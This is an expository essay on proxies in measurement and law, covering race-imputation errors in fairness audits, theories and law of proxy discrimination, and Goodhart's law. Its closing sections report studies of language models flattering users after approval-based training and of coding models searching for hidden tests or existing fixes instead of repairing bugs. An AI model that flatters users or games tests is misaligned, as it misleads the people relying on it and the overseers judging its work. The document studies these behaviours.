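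A larger sample won't remove these errors. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that, as the sample grows, the first method's estimate converges to the outcome among people *classified* as belonging to a group, which may differ from the outcome among its actual members.

Chen and colleagues estimated race from location alone for about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that also recorded the applicant's race. Assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps in loan approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Stricter rules for assigning applicants increased the overstatement. When the researchers required a probability above 90%, they could classify only 37% of applicants, and those tended to live in the most segregated areas, where loan approval also differed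 most.

Other studies have found errors in both directions. *STRATA* (2025) reports that Greenwald and colleagues found such errors biased measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. In the car insurance data that Xin and colleagues examined, misclassification varied with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions, and remained correlated with prices after the usual statistical controls. So an auditor can't assume that the true gap is larger than the measured one.

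### Surnames that change at marriage

Estimates of race from surnames are also less accurate for some women, because many women take their husband's name. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, studied more than 38 million voters in six states that record race. BIFSG correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men.

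Older voter files in North Carolina show the surnames women had before changing them. Among Hispanic women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race, BIFSG classified 10.9% correctly using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one. For Asian women, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 40.1%. There was no such improvement for women whose partner was of the same race.

These women also differ politically from other women of their race, so the errors don't cancel out. One leading method for correcting BISG's errors nearly doubled the apparent gap in party preference between Asian men and women. No one seems to have repeated this analysis for loans or insurance, but an audit comparing Asian women with Asian men could easily have the same problem, because women who marry outside their group may also differ in income or where they live.

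### Correcting the gap with weak estimates

If auditors knew the error rates of their estimates, they could often undo the distortion. In the insurance example, error rates of 25% and 5% shrank the gap to 70% of its true size, so dividing $70 by 0.7 recovers the original $100. But the error rates are hard to find without knowing anyone's race.

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) estimates how often classifiers misjudge a person's group by comparing the guesses of several classifiers. Suppose three classifiers each guess which of two groups a person belongs to, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right 70% of the time, all three will agree on about 37% of people. If each is right 90% of the time, they will agree on about 73%. Their accuracy can therefore be worked out from how often they agree.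 With more detailed patterns of agreement, the method can estimate separate error rates for each group, and for the people the audited model accepts and those it rejects.

The researchers prove that the method can recover the true gap exactly, given perfect knowledge of these patterns. It needs at least three classifiers. For two groups, each classifier must do better than guessing, which is easy to satisfy. The classifiers' mistakes must also be independent among people of the same group, which is a harder condition to meet.

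Zhu and colleagues tested the method on seven models that predict reoffending in the COMPAS data. They used three public classifiers that estimate race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. The table shows how far the measured gap in predictions between Black and other defendants was from the true gap.

| Method | Error, as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|
| Most likely group, uncorrected | 41 to 51% |
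| Weighted by probability | 58 to 67% |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for everyone | 11 to 31% |
| Corrected, separate error rates for each prediction | 15 to 45% |

The last method should be the best in theory, because it allows for errors related to the prediction. It did worse than the simpler correction, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this was because their conditions didn't hold within the smaller sets of people. In another test, on photographs of faces, they added noise to the guesses about each person's sex until only 58% were right. The uncorrected gap was off by 78%, and the two corrections reduced the error to 9% and 20%. But the researchers added the noise in a way that satisfied the independence condition, so this test can't show how often real classifiers meet it.

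They prefer weak classifiers partly to protect privacy, since an unreliable guess reveals little about any one person. A guess from a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time changes the odds that someone belongs to a group by a factor of only 1.5. But anyone with all three guesses can combine them, and if the guesses agree, the factor is about 3.4.

Independence is probably the condition most likely to fail. Zhu and colleagues recommend using classifiers trained on different data sources to encourage it, but that may not be enough when all three classifiers rely on surnames. If a Hispanic woman has taken her white husband's surname, all three may label her white, and the method will count their agreement as evidence of their accuracy.

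## When a neutral feature counts as a proxy in ethics and law

Measuring a gap between groups doesn't settle whether the feature behind it is objectionable. Almost every useful feature correlates at least slightly with race or sex, so banning all such features would leave models with very little useful information. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore looked for something more specific than correlation that makes a neutral feature a proxy. The law review article *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious" and observes that every attempt to define one assumes some relationship between race and the proxy.

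Hellman sorts the attempts to say when a feature counts as a proxy into three groups and tests them on two cases. In the first, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, so its algorithm has none. But the algorithm does have data on whether an applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In the second, the law forbids a bank to use race, and its algorithm has never had any data on it. The algorithm predicts repayment from postcodes, and as a result the bank turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.

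| View | What makes a feature a proxy | Support group | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | It predicts the outcome only through the protected attribute | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Historical | Past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Probably not a proxy | Proxy |
| Intentional | Someone chose it in order to select by the protected attribute | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

Hellman thinks that both cases plausibly feel like proxies, but none of the three views gives that answer for both.

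### Predicting through the protected attribute

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) treat proxy discrimination as a special kind of disparate impact. A neutral practice that burdens a protected group becomes proxy discrimination when it is useful to the firm at least partly because it burdens that group. The firm need not intend this or even know about it. An auditor can test for it by adding the protected attribute to the model and checking whether the feature still helps predict the outcome.

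Suppose 30% of people with a mutation make an insurance claim, compared with 10% of people without it, whether or not they belong to a particular support group. If half of the group's members have the mutation and 1% of other people do, 20% of members and 10.2% of non-members will claim. Membership therefore predicts claims as long as the insurer has no genetic data. Once the model includes data on who has the mutation, membership doesn't improve the prediction, so it was a proxy for the mutation. It is less clear whether using membership would be illegal. The US federal law on genetic discrimination covers health insurers and employers, and state laws differ on life insurers.

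In Prince and Schwarcz's own version of the case, the Facebook group campaigns to make testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers, more available to African Americans. An insurer that charged members more would burden both people with the variants and African Americans. But membership would probably predict claims just as well after the auditor controlled for race, so it would be a proxy for genetic information and not for race.

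Weerts and colleagues give a similar example. If education affects both people's vocabulary and whether they are religious, a hiring model that scores vocabulary could disadvantage religious applicants. On this view, vocabulary would still not be a proxy for religion, because it predicts qualifications through education.

The postcode is a harder case. Suppose 92% of white applicants repay in a richer area and 84% in a poorer one, while the figures for Black applicants are 90% and 82%. Even when the bank knows an applicant's race, the postcode still changes the expected repayment rate by 8 percentage points. Hellman expects real postcodes to behave like this because they also reflect wealth and income, and concludes that the statistical view fails to count them as proxies for race.

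She takes Prince and Schwarcz to require that a proxy predict *only* through the protected attribute, but they write "at least in part", so the postcode could count if some of its usefulness comes from race. They also require the protected attribute to carry information that neutral data can't capture more directly. If income and wealth explain why repayment differs by race, a bank could then stop its postcodes from being proxies by recording applicants' income and wealth, even though the gap in approvals might stay just as wide.

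The test can also depend on the algorithm. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, considers two features that carry exactly the same information. Ridge regression, a standard method that keeps a model's weights small, gives each feature a weight of 0.5 when trained on both, and a weight of 1 when trained on only one. An auditor will find that whichever feature they start with stands in for the other, so they can't tell from the numbers alone which is the proxy.

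### A history of discrimination

Johnson defends the historical view in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). As Hellman presents this view, a feature is a proxy for race when a chain of causes that began with acts of racial discrimination explains why the feature picks out the people it does. The bank's postcodes plausibly qualify, because past discrimination helped determine where people live.

Hellman earlier proposed and then criticised a version of this view that also required a correlation between the feature and the protected attribute. Johnson drops that requirement and calls the focus on correlation a "red herring". So if past redlining still explained why a postcode's residents looked like bad risks, the postcode could presumably remain a proxy for race even after its population had changed, and an auditor who measured only correlations would miss it.

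The historical view has trouble with the support group. People with a genetic disease would probably want to meet others who have it even in a society that had never mistreated them, so discrimination doesn't explain who joins. A defender could reply that the insurer's practice is wrong for another reason, perhaps because it discourages people from seeking support. Prince and Schwarcz count deterring socially valuable behaviour among the harms of proxy discrimination. But if that is the reason, the historical view explains only some of the cases that worry people.

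Hellman also objects to Johnson's method. Johnson wants to describe when a feature is, as a matter of fact, "about" a protected group. But she tests her account against cases that feel "morally dubious", assuming that such cases must involve a meaningful connection to the group. Hellman suspects that these intuitions instead reflect when people think the feature *should* be treated the same as race.

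### Choosing a feature in order to select by race or sex

US constitutional law takes the intentional view. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the law would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on women.

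On this view, neither the insurer nor the bank uses a proxy, because nobody chose the support group or the postcodes to exclude anyone. Even if the bank discovers the effect on Black applicants, it can keep using postcodes as long as it does so because they predict repayment. Historical redlining would count as using a proxy because, as Prince and Schwarcz describe it, firms refused to serve mostly Black areas as a covert way to discriminate.

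Frank Fagan gives another example in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* (2025). A bank may not refuse loans because of marital status, but its model shows that divorced people default more often, and that a changed surname and the number of joint accounts both correlate with divorce. The bank may lawfully consider these two variables provided it doesn't intend to deny loans to divorced people. But if a variable correlates strongly and conspicuously with a protected attribute and does little for any lawful goal, it is hard to believe that someone uses it innocently. Correlation can therefore matter on the intentional view too, as evidence of the user's intent.

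That kind of evidence is less useful when a standard algorithm selected the variable. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, calls the intent doctrines "essentially useless" for algorithms, because statistical optimisation has no intent. A person could still instruct a model to find a stand-in for race, but the earlier examples show that a model will do so without instruction.

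### Taking the definitions apart

Tschantz surveyed the definitions in earlier research and found that they combine several separate relationships. In the bank's case, these would be:

- capacity: the postcode predicts an applicant's race
- use: the postcode affects the score
- attribute unused: the model doesn't use race itself
- impact: the scores end up correlated with race
- consequential use: using the postcode causes that correlation
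- capacity-induced use: the model uses the postcode because it predicts race
- substitution: the model uses the postcode because it can't use race.

Some authors require only capacity for a feature to count as a proxy, which Tschantz finds too weak. A test for the gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia. Capacity also depends on the population. A feature might have no correlation with race across the world, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. It isn't obvious which of these correlations should matter for software that a company markets everywhere but sells mostly in Atlanta.

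Tschantz reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring capacity-induced use. Tschantz concludes that no set of these relationships is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The term fits better when more of the relationships hold and when they are stronger. Tschantz doubts that a ban could be based on a precise definition, because it would either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification.

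Which relationships matter depends on why proxies are objectionable. If discrimination law exists to prevent certain outcomes for protected groups, as Prince and Schwarcz believe, impact matters most. If the principle is that firms must not do indirectly what they may not do directly, the question is whether the model uses the postcode because postcodes predict race.

Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose 1997 article Tschantz discusses, thought the law bans even accurate discrimination partly because openly sorting people by race reinforces negative attitudes. A hidden proxy doesn't do that until someone notices it, so they hesitated to condemn its use before then.

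### What the concept is for

Hellman argues that examples alone can't settle which of the three views is right, because all three describe ways people really use the word "proxy". People want to know whether to treat the use of a feature as if it were the use of the protected attribute. Calling a feature a proxy in this sense means that whoever uses it needs as strong a justification as they would for using race or sex directly, not that using it is always wrong.

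Hellman illustrates this with proxy voting. A club member who can't attend a meeting may appoint someone to vote for her. If the rules instead let the club's president choose who votes in her place, that person is officially her proxy but can't properly stand in for her, because a vote should be an exercise of the voter's own autonomy. So the right concept of a proxy for voting depends on what voting is for, and Hellman argues that the right concept for discrimination likewise depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others.

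Discrimination means treating someone worse *because* of an attribute, and "because" can refer to reasons or to causes. Suppose Jack, an employer, consciously rejects race as a consideration but hires Jane, who is white, over Jamal, who is Black, because he unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified. Race caused his decision, but it wasn't his reason. If discrimination requires a reason, Jack didn't discriminate, and a feature can be a proxy only if someone chose it in order to select by race. If a cause is enough, all three views remain possible, and the choice among them depends on why race is protected.

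Hellman argues that a causal link is enough, and that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is more likely to demean them than doing so by, say, the first letter of their surname. On her view, a feature is a proxy for race if race influences the decision through that feature and using it expresses much the same thing as using race would.

This gives clear answers in some cases. If a hiring algorithm marks down graduates of Wellesley, it uses a proxy for sex, because people know that Wellesley is a women's college. A university that favours applicants who would be the first in their family to graduate isn't using a proxy for race, even if it aims to admit more Black and Latino students. Hellman thinks such a preference is much less likely than race to express denigration.

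Hellman finds the bank's use of postcodes a less clear case, but plausibly a proxy, because people associate lending by postcode with its racial history. Unlike Johnson, she thinks the history matters only because it shapes what people now associate with postcodes. She doesn't apply her account to the support group, but it could plausibly cover that case too, because genes help determine who joins, and rejecting members seems to express much the same thing as rejecting carriers of the mutation.

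Hellman's approach also makes it less important to decide what counts as part of a protected attribute. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, lawyers could argue over whether wheelchair use is part of disability or a proxy for it. On her account, the employer needs the same justification either way.

The account works less well for the proxies that machine learning is most likely to find. A model might combine commuting distance, word choice and gaps in employment into a score that closely tracks race. Nobody associates that combination with race, so rejecting people for it would express little about them, yet Black applicants could lose as many jobs as if the employer had used race openly. Hellman could reply that such features are still subject to the ordinary rules on disparate impact, which require a weaker justification. But those rules have been shrinking in the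 United States, which weakens that reply.

### The retreat from disparate impact in US federal law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which generally means intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which requires no intent. In a disparate-impact case, a neutral practice burdens one group more than others, and the organisation must justify it, for instance as a business necessity. Disparate-impact claims were therefore the natural way to challenge an unintended proxy.

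In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". On 10 December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Transportation has adopted a matching rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same on 24 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Private plaintiffs can't bring these claims instead, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that they have no right to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI.

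Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Swisher notes that in January 2026 the housing department proposed dropping its own disparate-impact rules and leaving the matter to the courts. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing such claims.

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, made the change that matters most for the bank. It removed the "effects test" from those rules and declared that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). On the bureau's reading, a bank that uses postcodes without meaning to exclude anyone by race doesn't break this law.

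The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, presents the change as clarifying what the statute requires, which consumer advocates dispute. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that fifty years of congressional, judicial and regulatory authority supported the effects test, which dated from 1977. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the bureau on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which helps to represent the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second suit against the rule.

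The Department of Justice argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to monitor outcomes by race and adjust their decisions until the numbers balance, which it says the Constitution forbids. This is a reasonable objection to racial balancing, but an organisation can also narrow a gap by choosing a better measure of what it wants to predict. In the hospital study, training a model on chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top-scoring group, even though the model did not use race.

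### Deliberate proxies and the 2025 memorandum

The federal government still objects to deliberate proxies. On 29 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent all federal agencies a memorandum with guidance for organisations that receive federal funds. Hellman quotes its list of neutral criteria that can act as proxies, which includes "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting. According to the memorandum, these criteria are unlawful if an organisation designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

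This is the intentional view, and in practice it applies to attempts to help minorities as well as attempts to exclude them. The university that favours first-generation students to increase racial diversity would be at risk under this view, but not under Hellman's. The courts may not agree with the memorandum, because *Feeney* makes intention necessary for a proxy but, as Hellman points out, existing law doesn't settle whether intention is also sufficient.

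The same reasoning could apply to labels. Suppose a hospital switches its model from predicting cost to predicting chronic conditions. If it does so because chronic conditions measure need better, the change should be safe under the memorandum. If it does so to enrol more Black patients, the memorandum's wording could make the new label suspect, even though the model would be identical. The memorandum would not apply to a hospital that kept the biased label out of convenience.

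### What private plaintiffs can still use

Agencies can change their own regulations, but they can't remove disparate impact from Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, because Congress wrote it into the statute. Derek Mobley is relying on that provision in a lawsuit. He is Black, over forty and disabled, and he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, sometimes by email at two in the morning. A court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in 2024, but his disparate-impact claims were still pending when Swisher wrote about the case in 2026.

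Title VII can therefore cover an unintended proxy, but this is hard to prove. Plaintiffs generally have to identify the practice that causes the gap, and when a model has a hundred interacting features, there may be no single feature responsible. Evidence is also hard to get. In May 2026 the court refused to give Mobley the results of Workday's own bias tests because it accepted that the company's lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. Law firms now recommend that employers run their tests through lawyers for this reason.

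A badly chosen label could also count as an employment practice, but much depends on what the employer must show in its defence. Tschantz quotes the legal scholar Pauline Kim's point that it is tautological to ask whether a model is "job related" if this only means that its variables correlate with the job. In a hiring model trained on biased reviews, the variables would correlate only with what managers wrote, not with the job itself. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich argue that an employer should have to show that its model's scores explain job performance rather than merely correlate with it. A court that adopted this standard would have to examine the label.

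In a 2024 rule, HHS extended its ban on discrimination to tools that support decisions about patients' care. Swisher describes the rule as a response to the algorithm that used spending as a measure of need. HHS declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly in the rule, which is separate from the Title VI regulations it changed in 2026.

Swisher wants the law to test a model's output instead of looking for a proxy among its features. The test uses mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. Suppose a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information between race and the recommendation is then 0.278 bits, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that you can determine either one from the other. If lawmakers set a limit of 0.1 bits, the law would presume that this model discriminates,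 and the employer would have to justify it.

This would be far easier to apply than any of the three views, but it doesn't separate proxies from other causes of a gap. In the earlier lending example, savings were the real reason repayment differed between the groups. A lender that approved everyone with savings would accept 83% of one group and 17% of the other, which comes to about 0.35 bits. That lender would fail Swisher's test by more than the hiring model does, so the outcome would depend entirely on what counts as a good justification.

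### State rules

States can keep disparate impact in their own law. New Jersey has adopted a rule that does so, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law bars. The Justice Department made a similar argument against its own former regulations.

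Some states mention proxies explicitly in their rules. California's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. This definition is the weakest form of the statistical view and doesn't require intent. But the regulations forbid using a proxy only where it discriminates, so correlation alone doesn't make a feature unlawful.

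Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. This covers unintended proxies and could cover a biased label. The amendment also bars employers from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". The statute doesn't define when a zip code is a proxy, so the philosophical dispute could end up in court. On the intentional view, the zip code clause would hardly ever apply to a machine learning system, while on the historical view it could apply to most uses of zip codes in hiring.

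The insurance tests that Colorado and New York contemplate measure gaps between racial groups, so they could detect an unintended proxy without anyone having to define "proxy". They could also detect the effects of a bad label, though they wouldn't show that the label was the cause.

### Inextricable links in European law

In EU law, the counterpart to disparate treatment is direct discrimination, which doesn't require intent and generally can't be justified. The EU's highest court ruled, for example, that insurers may not set premiums by sex, even though sex helps to predict claims. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart to disparate impact, covers neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage, and a firm can defend these as a proportionate way to achieve a reasonable aim. A bank that uses postcodes would therefore prefer a court to treat the case as indirect discrimination.

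Weerts and colleagues turn Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use into two tests for when an algorithm discriminates directly through a neutral feature. To pass the capacity test, the feature must have an "inextricable link" with the protected attribute, as pregnancy has with sex. To pass the use test, it must significantly influence how the model treats the person, and that treatment must be less favourable.

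UK judges have interpreted the link between a neutral feature and a protected characteristic strictly. In one case, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, so there was an "exact correspondence" with sex, even though most men were unaffected. The EU court has been somewhat more flexible. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief can be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

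Weerts and colleagues think that in all these cases, the person wouldn't have had the feature but for the protected attribute. Even a strong correlation isn't enough. In the well-known US census dataset they use as an example, all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands are men. A court would almost certainly accept that link, because "husband" means a married man. All 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but a court would be less likely to accept that link, because the EU court has refused to presume that a country's citizens all share one ethnic origin.

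By this standard, the bank's use of postcodes probably isn't direct discrimination, since people of every race could live in the same area. It could still be indirect discrimination, which the bank would have to justify. Membership of the support group would fail the UK test even if the law protected genetic information, because relatives and friends join such groups too.

A combination of features might count as a proxy even when none of them does alone. If a school once admitted only boys but now also admits girls, attendance alone may be a weak indicator of sex, but attendance combined with being above a certain age could identify men. Weerts and colleagues note that it is not yet clear how complicated a combination the courts will accept as a proxy. A model with hundreds of features could contain many such combinations that nobody has thought to look for.

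These tests apply to features, so they would not catch a biased label unless the model also relied on a closely linked feature. The law on indirect discrimination is more promising because it covers any neutral criterion or practice. Using cost to decide who needs care seems to qualify, and a hospital would find that choice harder to defend once researchers had shown that a better label was available.

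The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone brings a case. As Swisher describes it, the Act sorts systems by risk and requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they go on the market. The version adopted in 2024 classes systems for hiring, judging creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk, which covers both of Hellman's cases. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not anyone intended them, and to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A firm that trains a hiring model on performance reviews would have to state that the reviews stand for employee quality, although the Act doesn't say how closely the two must match.

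## What happens when a system is optimised for its proxy

A firm might show that its performance reviews closely track employee quality, but its evidence comes from a time when nobody was trying very hard to get high scores. Once a model searches for the highest scores, or people's jobs depend on them, the reviews can become a less accurate proxy for quality.

This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that patterns in past data tend to break down once someone uses them to control what happens. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

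### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose the firm's scores and its applicants' true quality each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, are jointly normal, and have a correlation of 0.7. An applicant's expected quality is then 0.7 times their score. Applicants who score 2 have an average quality of 1.4, and the other 0.6 is error in their favour. Applicants who score 4 average 2.8, so the shortfall doubles to 1.2. The firm's top picks will therefore be worse on average than their scores suggest, and the gap grows as the firm becomes more selective. But a higher score still predicts higher quality, and the relationship between the two hasn't changed. *Embedded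 Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because a firm that knows the correlation can correct its expectations.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimising a proxy pushes it outside the range where people observed its correlation with the goal. Among people who walk 2,000 to 12,000 steps a day, those who walk more may well be healthier. We can't infer much from that about someone who walks 60,000 steps a day to top a leaderboard, and who may be injuring their knees.

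*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. In a less obvious case, long answers to a question may tend to be good because informative answers take more words, but padding an answer won't make it more informative.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Applicants who learn that the firm's model favours a certain phrase will likewise put it on their CVs.

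The damage from strong selection depends on the largest errors. Suppose a platform scores 10,000 videos from 0 to 10, and a counting fault adds 100 points to ten of them at random. If the platform recommends the top 1,000, the fault hardly matters. If it recommends the top ten, it will pick the ten videos with faulty scores, which will be no better than average. They could be much worse than average if the extra points came from spammers who had bought fake clicks. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these two outcomes the weak version of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless, and the strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are (the tail of the error's distribution), which explains why the jointly normal example was so mild.

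### Engagement and what people say they want

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, social media companies aim to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements. This goal is too vague to determine which post to show next, so the companies use engagement as a proxy. They predict measures such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and rank posts by those predictions.

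In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well this proxy matches what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

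| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it succeeded on its proxy. Judged by what people said they wanted, it was only very slightly better than a simple list of new tweets, and it was worse for political tweets. One likely reason is that people reply to posts that annoy them as well as to posts they value, and the algorithm ranks a post higher when it predicts a reply of either kind.

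Survey answers don't necessarily show what people want more accurately than behaviour does. Economists have often trusted behaviour more, because people may give answers that sound respectable. Stated preferences, like behaviour, are also a flawed proxy if the aim is better public debate. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, out of the roughly twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

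The study covers a single moment and can't show lasting effects on attitudes. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The paper cites a study of Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on polarisation.

### Platforms that changed their target

Some platforms have since added other signals. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that surveys randomly chosen viewers about how well a video matches their interests, then trains a model to predict how other viewers would answer. According to the surveys, 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching a viewer's interests did match them, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by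 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a platform can move closer to what people say they want without losing engagement. The change was limited, because the predicted survey answer is one of several inputs and gives a video only a modest boost. Someone's rating of a video just after watching it may also differ from their opinion of an evening spent watching fifty.

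X is also changing its target, but it still relies on behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that the company is developing models to predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. X hasn't explained how much weight these predictions will carry. An insult is presumably more likely to get a reply from someone than to get them to finish a long post. By April 2023, though, the company's algorithm was already predicting whether someone would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

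Platforms also have to respond to users who game the ranking. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick examines X's public ranking code and reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and has written rules that would give those posts no credit for predicted replies. Part of the code isn't public, so the rules may not be in force.

### Training language models on approval

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers of language models have relied heavily on human approval. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits these choices, usually through the formula

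P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is another chain of proxies, in which the reward model's score stands in for a person's approval, and that approval stands in for the answer's quality.

Training can turn a mild human preference into consistent model behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the user and people prefer it 60% of the time. By the formula, the flattering answer scores about 0.4 higher. A language model that only maximises the score will flatter the user every time. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

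*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this process using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training continued, the ordinary reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The paper gives answer length as an example of a feature that a reward model could wrongly learn to favour, much as an image model can learn to look for a chest drain.

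Recent evidence suggests that raters do reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but in 51% of cases, on average, the models told them they were not.

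A total of 1,604 people then took part in two experiments. In one, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the community. In the other, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering model.

| Effect of flattery | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
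| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |

People gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less likely to apologise. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would be training it to flatter. The experiments don't show how much of the flattery in current models came from such training, because the researchers compared finished models and didn't vary the training.

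### Passing the test without doing the task

For programming, developers can replace human approval with a measure that looks more objective. They give the model a real bug from a software project and reward it if its repair passes hidden tests. This needs no human judge, so developers can do it on a huge scale, but passing the tests is still a proxy for a correct repair.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models 20 hard bug-fixing tasks from three large open-source projects and ran each model three times per task. The original programmers had already fixed these bugs, but Gui had removed every trace of the fixes. Nearly every model still went looking for the existing fix or the hidden tests instead of working out a repair. These attempts clustered on the hardest problems. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the results don't show how common it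 is in everyday programming.

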